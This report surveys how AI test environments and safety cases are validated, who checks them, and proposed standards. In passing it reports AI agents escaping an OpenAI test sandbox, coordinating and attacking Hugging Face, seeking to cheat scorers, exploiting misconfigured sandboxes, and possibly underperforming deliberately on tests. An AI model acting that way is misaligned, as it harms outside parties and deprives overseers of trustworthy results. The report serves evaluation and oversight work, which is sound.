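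That final figure is too pessimistic, because testing alone gave 95% and adding a second method doesn't weaken that evidence. The multiplication assigns zero confidence to cases where the methods turn out to be related. Still, engineers shouldn't claim 99.5% without checking for shared faults. In the table above, even a 5% chance of one fault common to all ten environments would raise the risk after ten passes from almost zero to about 0.8%.

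### Environment validity in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain a case until they retire the system. For an AI system, that would include revising the case whenever someone finds a fault in a test environment the case relies on.

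*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case based on an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system can't cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues develop one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They start with a specific danger, such as a system that helps a person without hacking experience find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They then choose capture-the-flag exercises that require similar skills, and argue that a system with low scores couldn't provide this help. A faulty environment could undermine this argument at several points.

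| Claim in the safety case | Fault that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| The exercises predict success in real attacks | The simulated network is unlike real ones |
| The pass mark separates different levels of skill | Broken tasks keep every score below it |
| The test ran without serious errors | A tool fails or the scorer rejects correct answers |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | The harness is weak, or the model deliberately does badly |

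Goemans and colleagues suggest expert opinion, experiments with people and independent reviews as evidence for these claims. They also warn that commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks the system does badly on. But they assume some claims without evidence, including that they have identified every relevant aspect of the tasks. The template also has no separate claim that the environment works as specified, so a developer could follow it without running a reference solution.

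*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates the questions of whether a test measures the intended property, whether its setting resembles real use, and what conclusions its results support. A score of zero on a broken exercise does not show that the system lacks the skill.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how quickly such doubts accumulate. They took a part of the template about responding to new kinds of attack, whose seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one component were the validity of an environment, and it had a 20% chance of being wrong, overall confidence could not exceed 80% even if the other six were certain.

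Barrett and colleagues used a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, who no longer recommend multiplying confidences in every argument, since two pieces of evidence may support the same claim in different ways. But they still multiply by confidence in any condition that a step depends on, such as the fidelity of a model. Environment validity is such a condition, because a low score in an invalid environment is not evidence that the system lacks the ability being tested.

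The confidence figures can be unreliable. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts and estimate the chance of various problems with the safety case. The copies put the chance that testers would bias their choice of tasks under pressure at 66%, and ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers. But copies of one model share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 experts would be.

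A confidence level can also hide a large risk. If the airline is 95% sure that harm occurs in less than 0.3% of runs but knows nothing about the other 5% of possibilities, the expected rate could be as high as

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.3%

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that doubt about software safety claims should be treated formally, because people can rarely be certain that such claims are true.

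Checking the scorer first can reduce that doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby modelled a safety argument that assumed its test oracle was correct, and found that faulty software passed 33% of the time. They then required evidence, before any testing, that the specification was clear enough to test against, which makes a correct oracle more likely. With this requirement, faulty software passed 13% of the time, and sound software passed slightly more often than before. The improvement required no extra tests, but its size is only illustrative because they made up the probabilities.

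## Who checks AI test environments now

The organisation that built an AI test environment usually gathers the evidence that its scorer works or that its network is sealed. Outside evaluators mostly check models, and do so at the developer's invitation.

### Builders and checkers

| Body | What it mainly checks | Who pays | Access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own models and environments | The developer | Everything | System cards, risk reports, some incident reports |
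| Contractors such as Irregular | Models, in environments they build | Developers | Models that customers supply | Some results, often through the customer |
| Non-profits such as METR | Models, risk reports, incidents | Donors, with free computing from developers | Whatever the developer allows | Reports that the developer can redact |
| Government institutes | Dangerous capabilities and conduct | Taxpayers | Models that developers volunteer | Selected results, some incident reports |
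| Benchmark authors | Their own tasks and scorers | Universities, grants, companies | The whole benchmark | Papers, and usually the code and tasks |
| Assurance firms | Company procedures and controls | The company under assessment | Documents and staff within an agreed scope | A certificate or a report for customers |

Developers know their environments best and have done some of the most thorough checks, such as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench and Anthropic's month-long freeze. But developers have little to gain from finding a fault in a safety test that their own model has passed, and they decide what to publish.

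Contractors work for the developer, which wants results within days. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed Pattern Labs (now Irregular) among the outside testers that added "an additional layer of validation for key risks". A year later, environments from the same company turned out to have an open internet connection. A developer can therefore count a contractor's test as outside validation of its model even when nobody has checked the test itself.

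Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but they depend on them for access to models. They also check their own environments. AISI itself disclosed both the harm from its tests with internet access and the head start in Zero Energy. After the tests with internet access, Anthropic analysed the runs in which its model had misbehaved and published the results alongside AISI's analysis. Few tests are also analysed by a second organisation with different interests, although in this case both organisations were mainly studying the model rather than the environment.

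Public benchmarks get the most outside checking because anyone can download them. Liu found the error in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard using only published files. Peer review is a limited check because reviewers judge the paper that describes a benchmark and rarely have the time or money to run every task. SWE-bench passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, and users found most of its known faults afterward.

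The private environments behind many safety decisions don't get this kind of attention. Publishing them would expose the answers to future models. Google DeepMind is trying another approach. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as using cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. Secrecy can protect a test's answers, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks can be solved.

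Evaluators' own environments also need checking. After the summer's break-ins, METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its evaluations and reported no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. An initial scan can miss incidents, and Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed one.

### Checking the model or checking the test

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models" that confirm or add to claims about those models' capabilities and safeguards. Under this definition, an outside laboratory could run a developer's broken test, get the same score and confirm the claim, because it would find the fault only if it examined the test itself.

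The clearest example of outsiders checking a company's test environments began in December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, wants to know how well these evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Its staff work at OpenAI's offices and can read selected evaluations, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and safety-case documents. They can also run some of their own tests on a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally.

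OpenAI decides which evaluations Transluce sees, and this could affect what the review finds. Suppose a developer has 40 evaluations and four are faulty. If reviewers examine ten at random, the chance that they see at least one faulty evaluation is

1 − (36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31) ≈ 0.70

If the developer picks the ten it has maintained best, the chance could be close to zero. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge how selective the sample was.

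According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI on a broader assignment. They will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. One of their four questions is whether evaluations can elicit such behaviour at all, which a positive control would help to answer.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using it internally, and that other dangers depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on models that OpenAI was still testing. An evaluator who saw only a finished model would not have seen the environment the agents escaped from.

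### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's account of that attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the most detailed outside examination of a faulty test environment so far. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

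METR set out to study the agents' behaviour but also found faults in the test. The agents installed software from a shared store that was not designed to keep its users apart. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, which the developers of the benchmark, ExploitGym, had not intended. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so a flag obtained by cheating would have passed.

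Ordinary checks could have revealed all three faults. An engineer trying to write a reference solution for an impossible task would have failed, and one submitting a correct flag obtained the wrong way would have seen the scorer accept it.

METR found that some of the records were unreliable. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

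OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions that METR could investigate, and it could redact any non-public information. METR first had two days on site. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave it more transcripts and invited it back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It could not test the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

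The scope excluded OpenAI's planned repairs and earlier incidents during training, so METR did not assess whether the rebuilt environments would be sound. In July, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own inquiry. METR did not see that report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

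METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which criticisms it softened. By contrast, an FAA inspector can arrive unannounced and doesn't need the airline's goodwill to come back.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

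METR has also reviewed the arguments that Anthropic builds on its test results. One review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about whether its models could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

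A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing wrong. But the same weak survey could be the main evidence for later models, when the risk is higher.

Reviewers' access has varied widely. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could judge the report's reasoning but not whether the tests had run as described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

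For a larger assessment published in November, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

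Readers can't easily check which figure is best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

Anthropic's power to redact did not stop METR from disagreeing with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

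### Federal policy

On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which AI companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a large gap because it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

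The government's voluntary framework for testing models might have settled some of this, but it was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell whether it required anyone to validate the tests. Congress has not settled the matter either. The Great American AI Act is still a draft, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April that Representative Sam Liccardo would not co-sponsor the AI bill Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing.

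The companies' own promises went further than the accord. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

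OpenAI's programme followed on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessors as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's pledge.

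### The evaluators' own conditions

More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had already proposed stricter terms in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares the letter's five conditions with the terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI.

| Condition in the letter | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control their reports and take no payment tied to their findings | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff |
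| Developers use several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four organisations |
| Evaluators publish their findings, with only time-limited redactions for critical interests | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce can take disputes to executives and a board committee |
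| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Transluce gets selected material, and OpenAI decides on further requests |

The pilot differs most from the letter in the access it gives Transluce, which says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also hard to reconcile with the third condition, since a model that is never released can still do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. However, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety.

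None of the letter's five conditions specifically requires anyone to check test environments. An evaluator with an employee's access could check them, but a developer could meet the conditions by embedding people who only test models. Some signatories also have a stake in the letter's demands. For example, Transluce's chief executive signed it, and Transluce hopes to embed its evaluators in more companies.

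### Independence and accreditation

METR avoids taking payment from the developers it assesses. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That money makes METR less dependent on any one company, but METR can't use it to buy access to an unreleased model.

Critics also object to personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks can't dismiss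 those supervisors.

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to address such conflicts with a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to report its working conditions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. It also finds that evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but the standard does not expressly forbid control by one. In addition, an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

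Tighter rules could close those gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back, a problem that is harder to fix while developers choose their evaluators. METR's admission about its work at OpenAI suggests that this concern is realistic. A regulator or an independent fund could assign the evaluators instead, but they would still need the developer's consent unless the law required access.

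Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business relationships and undergo independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would profit if developers had to buy it. The proposal still has merit, because accreditation would let someone other than the developer judge an assessor's competence. But companies normally choose and pay their own assurance firms, which creates a conflict of interest that METR avoids by refusing payment.

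The kind of accreditation also matters, because an auditor accredited to examine a company's security controls may know little about whether a hacking exercise has a solution. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A new service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the insurance-focused company AIUC tries to combine the two kinds of expertise. It pairs an audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents, but those tests would also need validating.

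### Whether outside evaluations change what companies do

Most evidence on this question comes from what companies and evaluators choose to disclose. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* also relies on public records of how companies responded, so private warnings may go uncounted, whether developers acted on them or ignored them.

METR's reviews have affected what Anthropic writes. After criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote a second review that expected changes to the public version. METR (2026) likewise reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the later one. Better documentation helps readers, but these reviews supported Anthropic's conclusions about risk, so they gave the company no reason to hold back a model.

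Outside scrutiny has also uncovered facts that a developer had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth break-in, which came to light before METR had examined anything, so the prospect of an outside review was enough to improve Anthropic's own review.

METR's complaints about incomplete data led OpenAI to release more. But public pressure after the Hugging Face attack probably did more to widen access than any evaluator's report. Altman promised employee-like access only after details of the attack had alarmed people in the field, and the programme that followed was narrower than he had promised.

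No developer in these cases delayed a release or withdrew a safety result because an outsider had found the test invalid. Few outsiders have had the chance to find such a problem before a release. Transluce's pilot is due to end in January 2027. If Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's evaluations misses deception, OpenAI will have to decide whether to reconsider the models that passed it.

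## What an environment should have to show before its results count

Transluce will need a standard for judging OpenAI's evaluations. The FAA publishes tolerances for flight simulators, but people who check AI test environments have only a few texts to work from. These are mostly voluntary and less than two years old, and several cover the evaluator or the model more fully than the environment.

### Codes and official guidance

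The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published on July 10, 2025, is among the most detailed. Developers can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later.

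Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter promise evaluations with three qualities. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test and free from flaws in method. External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. The Code lists ways to demonstrate each quality but leaves the choice to the developer. A developer might demonstrate external validity by documenting how the environment differs from the real world, so it could note that its simulated customers are unusually polite without measuring how much this changes the score.

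The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the developer searches early and can't find qualified ones, or the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier reference model. One condition for being "similarly safe" is that the model scores no higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks. If a broken benchmark gives every model zero, the new model meets that condition. The zero alone would not exempt it, because the developer must also allow for measurement error and foresee no materially different danger. But a fault in the environment could help exempt the model from the outside testing that might have revealed the fault.

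American guidance is less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on the first public draft of its guide, AI 800-2. Under the draft, which concentrates on capabilities, evaluators should define their objectives and choose benchmarks that suit them. In July, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to that first draft. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. Its own guidance is that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance and compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. However, the guidance excludes tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and advice on building new evaluations, which are the areas where most of the faults in safety tests have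 appeared.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Part 2, a technical specification published in 2025, explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI systems. Those standards already include a process for setting up a test environment and a report on whether it is ready. Parts on verification and validation and on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) were still in preparation when part 2 appeared.

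AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets conditions for outside evaluations, including the evaluator's independence. METR was already using its checklist by May 2026.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices for hacking tests. It follows these practices in its own tests and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them.

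By default, the environment must have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model. The tester verifies this before every evaluation and confirms that each task can be solved. Before the real runs, the model under test looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. It is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. The instructions in each prompt specify the permitted targets and actions, and a monitor alerts a person and ends any run that goes outside them.

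These practices address the main causes of the break-ins. After those incidents, Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. This finding supports checking the configuration every time.

The practices deal mainly with containment. A tester could follow all of them and still use a scorer that rejects correct answers. The practices also don't specify whether a run that the monitor stops counts as a failure. A similar choice changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a prompt forbids internet access, the test can't show whether the model would have stayed offline without being told.

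### Checklists for benchmarks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* applies to evaluations that other people build for the institute. The builders must show that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the evaluation, or one in each category if it has several. They must also write tests for any custom scorer and read the records of a trial run. One completed sample is weak evidence that the rest of a large set can be completed. If 20 of a category's 50 samples are impossible, the builder can still meet the requirement with any of the other 30.

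In the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask developers to state software versions, clear all data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment at release, among other things. One of their examples is KernelBench, which left correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. They rated benchmarks by giving one point per item, so a benchmark that met nine of the ten items on task validity would get nine points even if the one it missed was keeping the answers out of reach.

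Two research proposals rate benchmarks more broadly. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce. *BenchRisk* (McGregor and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 ways to reduce those risks. It gives more credit to precautions that do more to reduce the likelihood or severity of a failure, which is better than counting every item equally. All 26 benchmarks it examined had a significant risk in at least one of five areas: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. Both proposals are meant for benchmarks in general, so a good rating from either wouldn't show that an environment is suitable for a particular safety decision.

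### What the texts require and what they omit

The table compares the EU Code's provisions with Anthropic's practices. It also gives examples from other texts, including *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists what evaluation reports should document, and the published policy of SecureBio, the biological-risk evaluator that works with Anthropic.

| Requirement | EU Code | Anthropic's practices | Example from another text |
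|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Match the tools and set-up to expected use and likely attackers | Not specified | State the purpose before the test (International Network) |
| Verified configuration | Document the environment | Check isolation before every evaluation | Clear old data and isolate the answers (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Known scorer error | No methodological flaws that could undermine results | Not specified | Compare scores with human judgements (International Network) |
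| Evidence of realism | Show that results are a suitable proxy for real behaviour | Not specified | Document the assumptions that link behaviour to risk (*Singapore Consensus*) |
| Independent review | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Not specified | Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest (AEF-1) |
| Change control | Update the model's risk report | Repeat the isolation check | Freeze the environment at release (Zhu and colleagues) |
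| Disclosure of faults | Report serious incidents to regulators | Alert a person when a run leaves its scope | State whether redactions affect the conclusions (SecureBio) |

Neither the Code's rules for evaluations nor Anthropic's practices set an error rate above which a score no longer counts. Neither specifically requires a positive control, so a developer could report that it found no deception without showing that its test can detect any.

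The Code's rule on outside testing also doesn't require anyone to inspect the developer's own environments, though the Code holds outside evaluators to the same standards of rigour as the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar weakness in one developer's safety policy, which provided for outside advice on test methods only "as deemed appropriate". The paper gave the policy 25% on this criterion and recommended that outsiders check whether the methods are sound.

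Incident-reporting rules don't fill the gap. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. A scoring bug that harms nobody is not a serious incident, even if it changes a release decision. The deadline also runs from discovery, so it would not have started during the six months when nobody noticed Anthropic's open connection.

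### Engineering methods that carry over

Matching the amount of checking to the risk works as well for AI as for aircraft. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) points out that the main safety standards for software in aircraft, medical devices and cars all do this. It proposes a similar system for companies' AI agents, with four levels of autonomy. The number of test scenarios and the pass mark both rise from the lowest level, where an agent only makes suggestions, to the highest, where it acts on its own.

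Tool qualification also suits AI test environments. A scorer resembles a program that reads brake-test logs. If people also read every transcript, the scorer needs little qualification, but if it judges 100,000 transcripts alone, its developers need to test it on many cases with known answers. A simulated customer can also introduce errors, so it needs qualification too. Carmakers can keep a qualified tool unchanged for years, but when a company rents a language model as a judge, the provider may replace it.

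Renewed approval after changes may matter more for AI than for flight simulators. An FAA qualification ends when the simulator moves to another site, and moving an AI environment to another computing cluster could open a previously closed connection. The EU Code is more lenient with its reference models. If a reference model loses its status as safe, the developer has six months to find another or put the newer model through the full assessment. Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of their 262 papers dealt mainly with whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time, so research offers little guidance here.

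Approval of an AI environment is also less durable than approval of a flight simulator, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the pilot. An environment that one model treats as real may be obviously artificial to the next. Engineers can reuse evidence that the scorer works and the tasks are solvable, but they have to test again whether each new model can tell that the environment is artificial.

### Harm that has never occurred

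Comparison with real measurements is much harder to transfer to AI testing. If no model has ever helped someone shut down a national power grid, a developer testing for that ability has no real cases to compare with the simulation. Simulated rates of rare harm are almost as difficult to check. If the simulated rate is one in 100,000 actions, and an agent has taken 10,000 real actions without harm, the true rate could still be 30 times the simulated one.

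Engineers can instead compare parts of the simulation with their real counterparts. For the power grid, they could check that the simulated network runs the same software as a real one, and that security experts take about as long to break into it as they took to break into a similar real network in an authorised test. For misconduct, they could compare how often a model ignores minor warnings in the simulation and in real use. These comparisons make the simulation more credible, but someone still has to extrapolate from parts to the whole or from minor harm to serious harm. Crater's predictions had also matched test results before engineers applied it to a much larger piece of foam.

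The missing evidence matters more when a model fails at a dangerous task than when it succeeds. A model that breaks into a realistic network without a shortcut has shown a dangerous skill, even if the simulation misrepresents other networks. If it fails, the cause may be the environment. A developer can therefore reasonably add safeguards on weaker evidence than it would need to remove them. Safeguards added after a false alarm can block legitimate users, but the developer can repair the environment and run the test again.

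### Four grades of evidence

A practical scheme could base the checking on the decision, as NASA does, and use checks developers already know how to do. Each grade in the table includes the requirements of the grades above it.

| Grade | The result may be used for | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research and finding problems | A written purpose, a verified boundary and a list of known faults |
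| 2 | Comparing models | Every task is solvable, do-nothing agents fail, repeated runs agree and the version is fixed |
| 3 | Supporting a release decision alongside other evidence | Measured scorer errors, positive controls, a comparison with real use and a reviewer from outside the team |
| 4 | Serving as the main evidence for a release decision | Independent review with full access, a second environment from another builder and a check of whether this model recognises the test |

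The boundary belongs in grade 1 because an exploratory test can harm outsiders as easily as a final one. The weakest item determines the grade, and the grade applies only to a stated use. A company might reasonably base a release on a grade 2 test if a mistake would do little damage, but even grade 4 should not be the only protection if a mistake could kill people.

These requirements apply to results used as evidence of safety. A sign of danger in a grade 1 test is reason enough to investigate and, if the possible harm is severe, to add precautions during the investigation. An environment that tests for a harm that has never occurred may never get past grade 2, because nobody can compare its results with real use. A good result would then be a weak argument for release, and the developer would have to rely more on limited access, monitoring and other protections.

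Developers can assign the first two grades themselves, but someone with less stake in the outcome needs to assign the higher ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body to provide accreditation and funding for AI evaluation. Such a body could also assign reviewers to environments if it had staff who knew how to look for a broken scorer.

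### Grading the refund test

Suppose the airline wants to let its agent handle refund requests alone, and will let it grant refunds in at most 2% of cases where the customer isn't entitled to one. The test has a specification and a sealed boundary, so it begins at grade 1. The reference solution passes, but so does an agent that does nothing. The airline changes the scorer to require that the agent offer to change the flight. The do-nothing agent now fails and repeated runs give the same result, so the test reaches grade 2.

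For grade 3, the airline plants 60 forbidden payments in transcripts. The scorer misses 12, all of them vouchers. After repairing it, the airline plants 60 new cases, because the scorer may now recognise the old ones, and it catches them all. The airline then compares the simulated customers with its records. In the test, 10% of customers keep insisting after a refusal, but in the records 30% do. The agent wrongly pays 1% of ordinary customers and 6% of insistent ones, so the two mixes give different results:

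simulated mix: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

real mix: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%

The agent passes with the simulated customers but fails with the real mix. The airline could train the agent further or transfer insistent customers to staff. The airline could also have an employee approve every payment, which would make the agent's mistakes less serious and a grade 2 test more acceptable.

If the airline corrects the mix and a colleague from another department reviews the test, it reaches grade 3. It would need grade 4 only if it were the main reason to let the agent work unsupervised. When the company that supplies the simulated customer updates its model, the test no longer has a fixed version and drops to grade 1. It can return to grade 2 after a rerun of the known solutions, and to grade 3 once the airline has compared the new customers with its records.

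### Cost and delay

Much of the validation work concerns the environment, so developers can spread its cost over many models. Developers who object that they can't validate everything when new models arrive every few weeks would need to repeat only the checks specific to each model. If the shared checks cost $60,000 and the checks for each model cost $5,000, validation for 12 models costs $10,000 per model, compared with $65,000 if every check were repeated.

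Planned changes need not cause long delays either. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA has final guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A reviewer could approve a similar plan for an AI environment, covering routine software updates but not a new scorer.

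The saving is limited because developers have to repeat the attacks on the scorer with each stronger model. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A company that releases a model every month would have to start testing before training finishes or use the result for a less important decision.

### Secret tests

Publishing a test about biological weapons could teach people how to make such weapons and expose the answers to future models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state a test's aims and the context it represents. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, it also accepts "selective disclosure", so evaluators can withhold dangerous details.

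Outsiders can check secret material without publishing it. Under the EU Code, a developer can show that its results are reproducible by securely giving the test's data, code and environment to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. In the United States, NIST (2026) launched a programme on July 24 in which developers can volunteer models for testing on data that NIST keeps sealed. A public body that holds the data can prevent leaks, but its staff may overlook a broken task, so someone else should review a sample of the tasks. Developers can also publish the results of the checks, such as the scorer's error rates, and release tasks once they stop using them.

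SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance. It withholds dangerous or proprietary material but states whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions, so a reader who can't see the tasks would at least know whether the missing details matter.

### False comfort from a certificate

A grade could make people trust a test more than they should. Tuan and Sanyal propose a "Trust Certificate" for a specific version of an agent, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. In their trial, their preferred method for generating scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative. A certificate based only on those scenarios would leave more than half of the requirements untested, which a manager who saw the word "approved" might not realise.

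Truthful answers to a checklist can also fail to reveal a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The question on AEF-1's checklist is whether any evaluator works for the developer at the same time, so the correct answer was "No".

A grade should therefore come with a statement like the one the FAA issues for a flight simulator, listing the version, the approved uses and anything left untested. If someone later finds a fault, the developer should suspend the grade, identify every decision that relied on the affected results and publish corrected scores. A developer that had released a model partly because of those results would have to justify the release without them.
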